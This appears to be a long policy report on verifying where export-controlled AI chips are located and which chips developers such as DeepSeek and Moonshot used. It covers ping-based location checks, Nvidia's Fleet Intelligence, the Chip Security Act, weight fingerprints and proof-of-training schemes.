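Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, but not to tell two neighbouring data centres apart. An operator could move chips from an approved building to one across the road without the server detecting the move.

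### Why not use satellites or network addresses?

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists satellite positioning as another way to track chips. Satellite positioning is far more precise than pings, but the receiver works out and reports its own position, so anyone who controls the building can feed it a false signal or alter the report. Satellite signals are also weak indoors, and AI chips have no receivers. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a paper co-produced by a company that sells location checks, recommends satellite positioning for phones and laptops and pings for AI chips.

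A network address is even easier to fake. It shows where a connection joins the internet, so a server in Shenzhen can appear to be in Johor if its traffic passes through a rented computer there.

| Method | Typical accuracy | How an operator could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Metres | Transmit a false signal or alter the report |
| Network address | City or country | Send traffic through a computer elsewhere |
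| Signed ping | Tens of kilometres at best | Steal the chip's key or take over a landmark |

Pings are the least precise of the three in good conditions, but they are hard to fake. That matters more for export controls, because BIS mainly needs to know whether a chip is in China, not its exact location.

### How the checks can fail

#### Stolen keys

People with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key, as Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. Someone with a chip in China could then load its key onto an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would respond to location checks in the chip's place. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by features of the hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. A working system would have to tell millions of chips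 apart and prevent a computer from imitating a missing chip's fingerprint.

Each chip has its own key, so a thief who wants to hide 1,000 missing chips has to extract 1,000 keys. Stolen keys are therefore a bigger problem for checks on a few very valuable chips than for checks on large shipments, unless someone finds a cheap way to extract many keys at once.

A smuggler could also attack the landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald note that anyone who controls one can falsify its timings. If several independent organisations ran landmarks in the same region, the smuggler would have to take over more than one.

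#### Chips that are offline

Pings cannot locate chips that are switched off in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers can most easily divert them. Pings also cannot reach chips in some data centres, which keep them permanently disconnected from the internet for security reasons.

A deadline for chips to report their location would solve part of this problem. In the Super Micro case, the company's audit came about three months after the alleged diversion. If the contract had required every chip to respond from its declared location within a month of delivery, the missing responses would have been obvious about two months before the audit. The company could then have stopped later shipments, though not recovered earlier ones. The alleged replica servers could not have hidden the diversion, because they did not work and had no keys.

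For chips that have to stay offline, Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests, an idea from Grunewald and Tim Fist's earlier work on smuggling. BIS would pick a few serial numbers, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from China in time. Embassy staff would still have to check for replicas and swapped serial numbers.

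Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% a year, which would be 45 chips at a site with 10,000. Asking for 59 chips, the sample needed to detect a 5% loss with 95% probability, would more than double that number. Asking for five would be much less disruptive, but would reliably catch only an operator that had lost about half its chips.

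#### Too few landmarks

If the nearest landmark is 1,500 kilometres away, even a chip that is where its owner says it is will reply too slowly to rule out many other locations. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites earlier research which found that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. BIS could start with far fewer by concentrating on Southeast Asia and other places where it suspects diversion.

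#### Older chips

To report its location, a chip needs a protected key and software that can use it. Many older chips lack one or both, and nobody can force a smuggler to install an update on chips that are already in China. Location verification will therefore be most useful for new sales, and would do little to find the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers may already have delivered.

If a chip's owner can reinstall older firmware, the basic software built into a device, a location feature added by an update may not stay installed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that H100s appear to have some protection against this, but that it is probably not secure enough.

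### From proposals to a product

Two Washington think tanks published influential proposals in 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed that future chips contain a secure module able to enforce rules. For example, a chip could require a renewable digital licence to run at full speed. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had the narrower aim of finding out where chips are without controlling what they do. It compared several methods and concluded that measuring signal delay was the most promising.

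The narrower proposal has advanced faster, largely because the hardware already exists. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update, which a former Intel firmware engineer told the publication would not be much work. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and running the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the prices assumed earlier, $12.5 million would buy about 25 B200 servers.

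*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates ping-based tracking as highly feasible and estimates that it would take two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald include it among measures that would take about one year. The shorter estimate seems more plausible for a basic system, since developers have already built a rudimentary version for H100s. A version that could withstand a well-funded smuggler would presumably take longer.

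#### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own software in December 2025 and later named it Fleet Intelligence. A data centre installs a small program, called an agent, on its servers. The agent sends Nvidia information about each chip's power use, temperature, workload and faults. Nvidia offers the service for free and presents it mainly as a way to keep large data centres running smoothly.

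Nvidia's service can also help locate chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* relays a Reuters report that the service estimates location from the delay between customers' systems and Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as ordinary internet location services. Separately, the chips sign data about their identity and software, and Nvidia checks the signatures every day or on request.

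If the signature and the timing belong to separate exchanges, a computer in Malaysia could answer the timed messages while forwarding signed data from a chip in China. Nvidia's technical description explains how the signature works but not how the service calculates location, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well it would resist this trick.

Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, but it checks signatures only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H100 prototype suggests that Hopper chips could support signature checks too. Without signatures, a report on an H200 is little more reliable than a statement from the company that owns it. This gap matters less for sales to China itself, because Nvidia has stopped selling H200s there, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

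#### Can customers refuse it?

In 2025, Nvidia described its Fleet Intelligence service as optional and said that customers would install it themselves. On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for "neocloud" providers outside the United States. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. According to a Tom's Hardware headline that month, a similar condition applies to cloud providers in Southeast Asia that want to be official Nvidia partners.

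Other customers can apparently still decline, including American cloud companies and foreign businesses that buy chips for their own use. A front company could therefore decline by describing itself as an engineering firm instead of a cloud provider. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not given a start date, a list of chips covered or the consequences for a provider that refuses. A provider could also remove the agent after delivery. Nvidia would see that the chips had stopped reporting, but its main sanction would be to refuse further sales.

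Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. 100,000 H100s would make up 0.5% of the computing power that King estimates was sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, and 100,000 B200s would make up about 1.25%. The software therefore monitors only a small part of the market for now, though the new requirement should raise that share considerably.

Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the location of their products "for BIS audits". An auditor should get the results directly from Nvidia's servers rather than from the customer, who could edit a downloaded report. Ideally, BIS or an independent auditor would also run some of the landmarks, since Nvidia earns money from the customers it is checking.

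### What would the Chip Security Act require?

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require some kind of location check on advanced chips sent abroad. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025, with Bill Foster, a Democrat and physicist, among the cosponsors (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

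Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The bill is more flexible than that. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible ways to comply. In practice, these would be:

- Inspections: someone visits the data centre and counts the chips.
- Company attestations: a company certifies that the chips are where they should be.
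- Pings: the chip answers a landmark server.

Commerce would decide which to require, and that choice could matter more than the bill itself. Company attestations are a form of self-certification, so if Commerce accepted them alone, chip sellers would sign documents much like the ones that failed in the Super Micro case. (Engineers also use "attestation" for a chip's signed reply, which is much better evidence.) Inspections are stronger, but the March version calls only for "periodic" ones. Rehman (2026) objects in a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, that this wording does not require random or short-notice visits.

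Rehman also criticises the deadlines. The original bill gave Commerce 180 days to require security measures, and the March version allows a year. Commerce would have two years from enactment to assess stronger measures, and up to two more to require them. If Congress passes the March deadlines this month, basic checks might not be compulsory until December 2027, and stronger ones until late 2030. By then, most of today's chips will probably be out of date.

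A useful provision that has attracted less attention would require companies to tell BIS when a security measure fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check for faults. This suits the timing method well, because the company would have to explain a slow or missing reply even though it doesn't prove that anyone smuggled the chip. The March version would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Without such a record, BIS could verify that a chip replied from Malaysia but might not know whether it was supposed to be there.

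#### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

Foster gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November, saying that Nvidia's representatives had answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster is a sponsor of the bill and has an interest in making it sound practical, so his recollection of a private conversation is not strong evidence by itself. Better evidence is that Nvidia had announced software that estimates location before the association objected, and now requires some customers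 to use it.

The association has a better case if "feasible" means reliable against smugglers. No large public test has shown that pings work against people who are trying to defeat them, and other chip companies may be less prepared than Nvidia. But the March version requires only "techniques that are feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law, and it allows inspections, which BIS has carried out for decades. The Congressional Budget Office also expects the cost to companies to stay below the federal threshold for an expensive mandate. The bill as a whole therefore seems feasible, even if one of the methods works poorly.

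#### Would it create a back door?

In July 2025, after American politicians had begun calling for chip tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors (hidden ways for an outsider to get into a device) in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, and Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* reports that the company has also denied putting spyware in its services.

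The bill's supporters say it rules these features out. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the bill may not be read as requiring measures that hinder a chip's performance, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area.) The clause stops Commerce from using the bill to demand a kill switch, but it does not appear to forbid a company from adding one.

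Answering a ping doesn't require a back door, because the landmark only needs a signed number and a time, and neither gives it control over the chip. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how hard each chip is working, so a customer might reasonably worry about what Nvidia or the US government could learn. Nvidia has tried to address this by publishing the agent's code, which lets customers check what it sends, and by making the agent unable to change a chip's settings. Customers still have to trust the firmware inside the chip, as they did before.

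China's concern about possible later steps is more understandable. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, which would require an advanced chip to have a licence to operate and to prove that it has one before connecting. This resembles the 2024 CNAS proposal, and it would work much like a kill switch if the US government refused to renew a company's licence. It might also lead foreign customers to buy Chinese chips, which would not be subject to these checks.

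### Where the bill stands

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga proposed an amendment to add chip security in June 2026, and Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the final House version contains the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills, and that Congress is on track to pass it within days. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the House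 Rules Committee was due to consider the text on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. The president would then have to sign it. Nvidia helped get a different chip bill removed from last year's defence package, but this time it has said it wants to work with Congress against smuggling.

### The right place but the wrong user

Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. It measures the delay between a landmark server and the chip, which a customer's connection does not affect. If ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia goes ahead, all 36,000 B200s could answer a landmark server in Singapore within a few milliseconds while engineers in Beijing used them to train a model.

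Location checks could make renting chips more attractive, because they raise the risk of smuggling but not of renting. A data centre with a barred tenant also has good reason to cooperate, because a record of prompt replies to the checks would make it look like a trustworthy customer.

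## Can an AI developer's account of the chips it used be checked?

Inspections and location checks start with the chip, but an auditor can also start with a finished AI model and ask which chips its developer used to train it. Developers sometimes disclose some of this, and outsiders can partly check what they disclose with arithmetic or by examining the model. These checks are better at showing how much computing a developer used than where the chips were, although whether anyone broke US law often depends on the location.

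### What developers publish

A developer that releases a model often publishes a technical report with it. The report may give the type and number of chips, the chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) and occasionally the data centre. No regulator checks these figures first. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, brings together several examples:

| Model | Developer | Chips | Chip-hours |
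|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | 2,048 H800s | 2.788 million |
| ERNIE 4.5 | Baidu, China | 2,016 H800s | Not given |
| MiniMax-M1, one stage only | MiniMax, China | 512 H800s | 258,048 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, United States | H100s, number not given | 2.1 million |
| Apertus-70B | Swiss public institutions | 4,096 H200s | About 6 million |

An outsider can compare the last two columns only when a developer reports both figures. Apertus's 6 million hours would take 4,096 chips about two months, which is reasonable. MiniMax's stage lasted three weeks, and its 258,048 hours is exactly 512 chips × 21 days × 24 hours, so the figure was probably calculated that way rather than read from a usage log.

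Many developers publish nothing about their chips. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) searched the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. For more than 40% of them, they found no sign of which chips the developer had used for training. The true share may well be higher, because their software treated terms such as "CUDA", Nvidia's programming system, as strong evidence, and a developer may mention CUDA only to explain how to run the finished model.

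### Testing DeepSeek's figures for V3

DeepSeek gave an unusually full account of V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training run and another 124,000 for later stages. It puts the cost at $5.6 million, assuming chips rent for $2 an hour, and notes that this excludes earlier research and experiments.

The type of chip matters legally. Until the October 2023 rule, Nvidia could sell the H800 in China without a licence but needed one for the H100. The H100 is no faster at arithmetic than the H800, but it has faster connections to other chips.

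Anyone can check whether the hours are plausible, starting with a standard approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and parts of words in the training text. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to correct the weights.

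V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the smaller number belongs in the formula:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

An H800 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If it achieves 35% of that in practice, which is fairly typical, it manages about 346 trillion:

3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (346 trillion × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 2.6 million chip-hours

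This almost exactly matches DeepSeek's 2.664 million, but the match is partly luck, because assuming 25% would give 3.7 million hours and assuming 50% would give 1.8 million. DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic in 8 bits, at which an H800 can in theory work twice as fast. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses somewhat different formulas and arrives at about 2.5 million hours.

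A comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 is more informative. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that training Llama took 30.84 million H100 hours, and mentions that some people doubt DeepSeek's much lower figure for V3. Dividing each model's training operations by its chip hours gives an average of about 342 trillion operations per second for Meta's chips and about 343 trillion for DeepSeek's. This removes one reason for doubt, because DeepSeek was not claiming to get more work out of each chip than Meta did. V3 needed about a twelfth as many operations, mainly because it uses so few of its parameters at a time.

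The calculation still relies on DeepSeek's figure for the number of training tokens. Outsiders cannot check that figure, although they can count V3's parameters because DeepSeek published the weights. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens as it reported, the run would have taken about twice as long. The formula also covers only the final training run, so it leaves out failed attempts and any other chips the company may own.

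#### Why a plausible total does not identify the chip

Many combinations of chips could have performed V3's 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The table below assumes that each chip achieves 35% of its 16-bit speed and that training takes 54 days, as DeepSeek's figures imply.

| Chip | Chip-hours | Number of chips | Could Nvidia sell it in China without a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 8.4 million | 6,400 | Until 2022 |
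| H800 | 2.6 million | 2,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H100 | 2.6 million | 2,000 | No |
| B200 | 1.2 million | 900 | No |

The formula gives the same result for the H800 and the H100, although only the H800 was legal to buy in China. A developer could therefore replace one chip's name with the other's in its report, and the arithmetic would still look right. The formula also doesn't include location, so the result would be the same whether the developer did the work in Hangzhou or on rented chips in Johor.

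The engineering details in the V3 report are better evidence. DeepSeek gave the speed of the connections inside each server as 160 gigabytes per second, which is about right for H800s and far too slow for H100s. It also described considerable effort to hide communication delays. A company could invent such details, but it would have to keep them consistent throughout a long technical document that many specialists have studied. The details make it likely that DeepSeek developed V3 on H800s, but they cannot show that it had no H100s elsewhere.

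### The allegations about DeepSeek's later chips

DeepSeek had other chips. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, bought 10,000 Nvidia chips in 2021, before the controls began, according to *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled NVIDIA Chips*. In June 2025, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek also had large numbers of H100s. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

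In December 2025, press reports accused DeepSeek of using smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia said the smuggling described seemed "far-fetched" but that it follows up every tip, according to ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*.

The following month, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, accused Nvidia of helping DeepSeek to get more out of its H800s. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that he cited records in which Nvidia praised "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware". Almost the same phrase appears in DeepSeek's own V3 report, so Nvidia may have been repeating what DeepSeek had published. The records may therefore not be independent support for DeepSeek's account, even though one of its critics cited them.

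The most specific official allegation came in February 2026, when a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of the chips' use before releasing the model, but would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*.

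DeepSeek released V4 in April. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the number of parameters and tokens, but the sections on infrastructure and pre-training do not name the training chips or give the number used or the hours they ran. DeepSeek tested one important piece of software on Nvidia and Huawei chips, which fits press reports that it trained V4 on both.

DeepSeek described its hardware in detail when the chips were lawful, but much less fully after officials had accused it of breaking the rules. It may have said less because admitting to Blackwell chips could have brought US sanctions, and because the Chinese government was pressing companies to use Chinese chips.

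The amount of computation needed to train a model doesn't establish which chips were used. The larger version, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so it needed about 9.7 × 10^24 operations. At 35% of peak 16-bit speed, that is about 3.4 million chip-hours on B200s or 7.8 million on H800s. If High-Flyer's 10,000 chips were A100s, as was widely reported, they could in principle have done the work in about 100 days.

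#### A fingerprint in the weights

Stronger evidence appeared in November 2026, when Will DePue published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. His method relies on the random numbers that developers fill a new model with before training. Software generates these numbers from a starting number called a seed and divides the work among the chip's processor cores, so the same seed produces a different arrangement of numbers on a chip with a different number of cores. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals.

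DePue searched for those traces by trying about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout. DeepSeek's V3 matched Hopper chips, but the method cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100 or H200. The smaller V4-Flash matched Blackwell chips with 148 cores (the B200 or B300), and V4-Pro matched Blackwell chips with 152 cores (the GB200 or GB300).

The matches are very unlikely to be due to chance. Because there were so many combinations, DePue expected the best accidental match to reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result exceeds random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six Chinese models that matched Blackwell was between 49 and 1,385 sigma. He also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and its results matched the disclosures every time. Twenty-four correct results are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%, but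 other researchers can repeat the analysis because the weights are public.

The method identifies the type of chip that created the starting numbers. DeepSeek could have created them on a Blackwell chip and then trained on another type, though it would have had little reason to. A match also does not show where the chip was or how DeepSeek got access to it. Before the November 2026 rule, renting Blackwell chips in Malaysia was usually legal, but shipping them to Inner Mongolia required a licence. DePue's evidence therefore supports the official's claim about the type of chip but not the claim about its location.

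The fingerprint may also be hard to use again, because DePue has published the method and a developer can now generate the starting numbers on an older chip or an ordinary processor. This would take very little time compared with the training.

If DeepSeek rented its Blackwell chips lawfully, it could dispel most of the suspicion by naming the data centre and letting the operator confirm the rental hours. But doing so could get the operator into trouble with the US government, so DeepSeek's silence is weak evidence of guilt.

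#### Moonshot

Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, had also said it used H800s for earlier models. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably for training. Stan (2026) reports in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* that Jensen Huang disagreed. Neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment.

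In November, Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026).

Unemployment Labs found that Kimi K3's fingerprint matched a GB200 or GB300, which fits Kratsios's statement but not the B300 rental. The rental would also have been too small. DePue estimates that K3 needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, whereas 32 servers with eight chips each would hold only 256 and would need about two years. However, a small part of an earlier model, Kimi K2.7-Code, matches a B200 or B300. The public evidence that Moonshot had access to Blackwell chips is therefore fairly good, but the evidence about where it used them is mainly one official's statement and some disputed documents.

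### What a cloud provider's records can add

If a developer rents its chips, the data-centre operator has its own records of the work. Operators keep many of them for billing and maintenance, and an auditor can use them without opening a customer's files. Suppose DeepSeek had trained V3 at a rented data centre. The operator's records should contain:

- Identity and billing: the name of the customer or reseller that paid, although customer checks may not reveal who was behind it.
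- Chip-hours: about 2.7 million.
- Power: up to 2.6 megawatts for 54 days, if the 256 servers used as much as H100 servers.
- Network traffic: roughly 60 terabytes of training text coming in, at four bytes per token, and less than one terabyte going out when DeepSeek copied the finished model.

The chip-hours are especially useful because they limit how much computing the customer could have done. A customer who paid for only 100,000 hours on H800s cannot have trained V3 there, while one who paid for 3 million could have, but might have used the hours for something else.

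#### Telling one kind of work from another

To apply the November 2026 rule's exception for recommender systems, an operator has to recognise one. Some signs are visible from outside:

| Sign | Training a language model | Running a chatbot | Running a recommender system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load during the day | Nearly constant for weeks | Rises and falls with users | Rises and falls with users |
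| Traffic between servers | Very heavy | Often light | Can be heavy, as servers look up stored data |
| Traffic with the internet | Mostly training data coming in | Constant small requests and answers | Constant small requests and answers |
| Use of the chips' arithmetic units | High | Lower | Often low |

An operator should usually be able to recognise a large, conventional training run. Thousands of chips work on the same problem for weeks and exchange results constantly, while little data leaves the data centre.

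Chatbots are harder to distinguish from recommender systems, because both answer a steady stream of requests from the public. Older recommender systems are recognizable because they spend much of their time fetching stored information about users and videos, which leaves the arithmetic units idle. But newer ones often use the same basic design as language models. Training a recommender system can also produce traffic that resembles a language model's.

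Reinforcement learning makes a developer's account harder still to check. In this stage of training, a model produces large numbers of answers, which looks much like running a chatbot, and learns from the ones that score well. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a series of specialist models for V4, and *DeepSeek-V4* discusses producing these answers together with serving AI agents because both need fast responses. MiniMax's three-week stage was also reinforcement learning. It used 512 H800s, which come to about 8 million TPP, and a foreign data centre could provide that much without reaching the rule's threshold of 12 million.

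For a big customer, even a small error in classification matters. At ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster, training a chatbot on 1% of the chips would exceed the threshold but hardly change the site's total power use and network traffic. The operator would be more likely to detect the training if the customer kept its recommender system on separate servers with their own network and power meters.

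#### Making training physically difficult

An operator could also limit what customers can do. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) mentions a 2024 proposal to separate types of work by using network equipment outside the chips to limit bandwidth. Servers exchange far more data during training than when running a finished model, because training requires them to share updates to the weights.

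DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters, so a full set of updates at two bytes each takes up 3.2 terabytes. A connection of 1 gigabit per second, which is plenty for text, would take about seven hours to send it. DeepSeek's largest batches contained 94.4 million tokens, so V4-Pro needed at least 350,000 training steps. Sending a full set of updates at every step would take about 280 years.

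However, developers can exchange updates less often. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, does so about once every 500 steps, which would reduce the 280 years to about seven months. An operator would therefore have to set a much lower limit than the simple calculation suggests, which could affect honest customers. The limit would also not help to check a customer whose exempt recommender system needs fast connections.

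### Could a developer prove how it trained a model?

The methods so far try to catch a developer that has not cooperated. Researchers have also designed ways for a willing developer to prove its account. Yonadav Shavit set out an influential scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In simplified form, it works like this:

1. While a chip is working, its firmware occasionally records a hash of the weights in its memory. A hash is a short code that changes completely if the data changes at all.
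2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including the data, the program and regular copies of the weights, called checkpoints.
3. An inspector chooses some chips at random and reads their hashes. The developer has to show which point in the transcript each hash came from.
4. The inspector re-runs a few randomly chosen parts of the training to confirm that each checkpoint really leads to the next.

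This would connect particular chips to a particular model, which neither a technical report nor a fingerprint can do reliably. But it assumes that inspectors have a complete list of the developer's chips, can get access to them, and can trust the firmware. A developer with an undeclared data centre could secretly train models there.

Later in 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud developed the part about training data in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They called their approach "proof-of-training-data". A developer commits to its data and random seed in advance, so it cannot pick convenient ones later. The checker also uses the fact that language models temporarily do better on text they have just seen. If a checkpoint does not do better on the text that supposedly came just before it, the transcript may be false. The method caught a wide range of forgeries in tests,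 but the models tested were far smaller than V3.

A large developer could afford this check. If DeepSeek had saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints while training V3, an inspector who re-ran 59 of the intervals between them would have a 95% chance of catching a forger who had faked 5% of the intervals. The re-runs would take about 157,000 chip-hours, or 6% of the original run, and cost $314,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. At eight bytes per parameter, the checkpoints would take up more than 5 petabytes.

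#### The problem of rounding

Re-running a calculation to check it only works well if it gives the same result each time. Chips round numbers after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Over many steps these differences grow, which makes a forged result harder to tell from a genuine one.

Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh proposed a way for a checker to reproduce a training run exactly in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). The trainer works at a higher precision than necessary and records how it rounded borderline results, so that the checker can round them the same way. They obtained identical results on three types of Nvidia chip, with models of up to about 117 million parameters. DeepSeek has since built software for V4 that makes its training exactly repeatable. Its purpose was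 to make faults easier to find, but it would also help an inspector.

Perfect repeatability has a drawback for export controls, because if three types of chip give identical results, re-running the training cannot show which one the developer used. The chip would have to sign the record with a secret key, as it does when it answers a location check. Together, the two would be strong evidence, since the signed record could show that a chip had worked on a certain model, and the signed answer to a location check could show that the same chip was in, for example, Malaysia at the time.

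#### Newer proposals

Some recent work monitors network traffic instead of trying to secure every chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* builds on network taps and "digital perimeters", which it says researchers proposed in 2025. A digital perimeter commits the operator to a record of the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers, so that nobody can alter the record later. An auditor could then request a small random sample of the traffic and compare it with the developer's account. This approach suits older chips whose firmware nobody trusts, but somebody still has to install the equipment and check for hidden cables.

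A claim that chips are only running a finished model is easier to test. An inspector can check whether a trusted copy of the model gives the same answers as a sample of the originals. In *DiFR* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues tested a method of this kind that allows for rounding differences. Using no more than 300 tokens of output, it almost always detected when the model had been swapped for a more heavily compressed version. An operator could check a customer's chatbot in the same way if the customer agreed to provide a copy of the model.

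Cryptographers have also developed zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data, but these are still much too slow. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters. V4-Pro uses almost 5,000 times as many parameters for each token, and even if proving one of its training steps took no longer, proving all 350,000 steps would take about ten years.

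### Why developers and customers might refuse

Shavit's transcript would contain a developer's training data and methods, which are among its most valuable secrets. An inspector could reduce the risk of a leak by examining the transcript on a secure computer at the developer's site and taking away only the result. Even then, Chinese developers are unlikely to accept an American inspector, or American developers a Chinese one. They would be more likely to accept an inspector whom both sides trusted.

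Privacy is a weaker objection to checking billing, power and traffic volumes, because these figures reveal little about a customer's users, but they can still reveal the customer's commercial plans. A competitor who learned that a company had just begun using 10,000 chips around the clock might guess that a new model was coming.

Nvidia's H100s and later chips offer confidential computing, which uses encryption to hide a customer's program and data even from the operator that owns the server. The operator can still see how many chips the customer uses, for how long, and how much data goes in and out, so it can still put an upper limit on how much training the customer did. Confidential computing can also help an auditor, because the chip can sign a hash of the software it is running. A customer could show its recommender program to an auditor once, and the operator could then confirm that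 the chips were running only that program, without seeing any user's data. The auditor would have to make sure the program could not load a different model later.

The most serious difficulty is that the United States cannot compel a company in Hangzhou or Beijing to keep a transcript or answer questions. It can threaten to put the company on the Entity List, but the administration has held off listing more than 100 companies, including DeepSeek. Although a panel of US agencies had approved the additions, the administration wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

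Washington has more influence over the data centres that rent chips to these developers, because those data centres need American chips to expand. When BIS licenses a data centre under the November 2026 rule, it could require the operator to record chip-hours, power and traffic for each large Chinese customer and show the records to an auditor. That would not help with chips already in Inner Mongolia, where the operator has no licence that BIS could revoke.

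## Would penalties, outside auditors or whistleblowers make company reports more reliable?

A company that lies about a customer usually does so to make a sale. The profit is nearly certain, but the company is penalized only if BIS finds out, so whether lying is profitable depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught.

### When does a doubtful sale pay?

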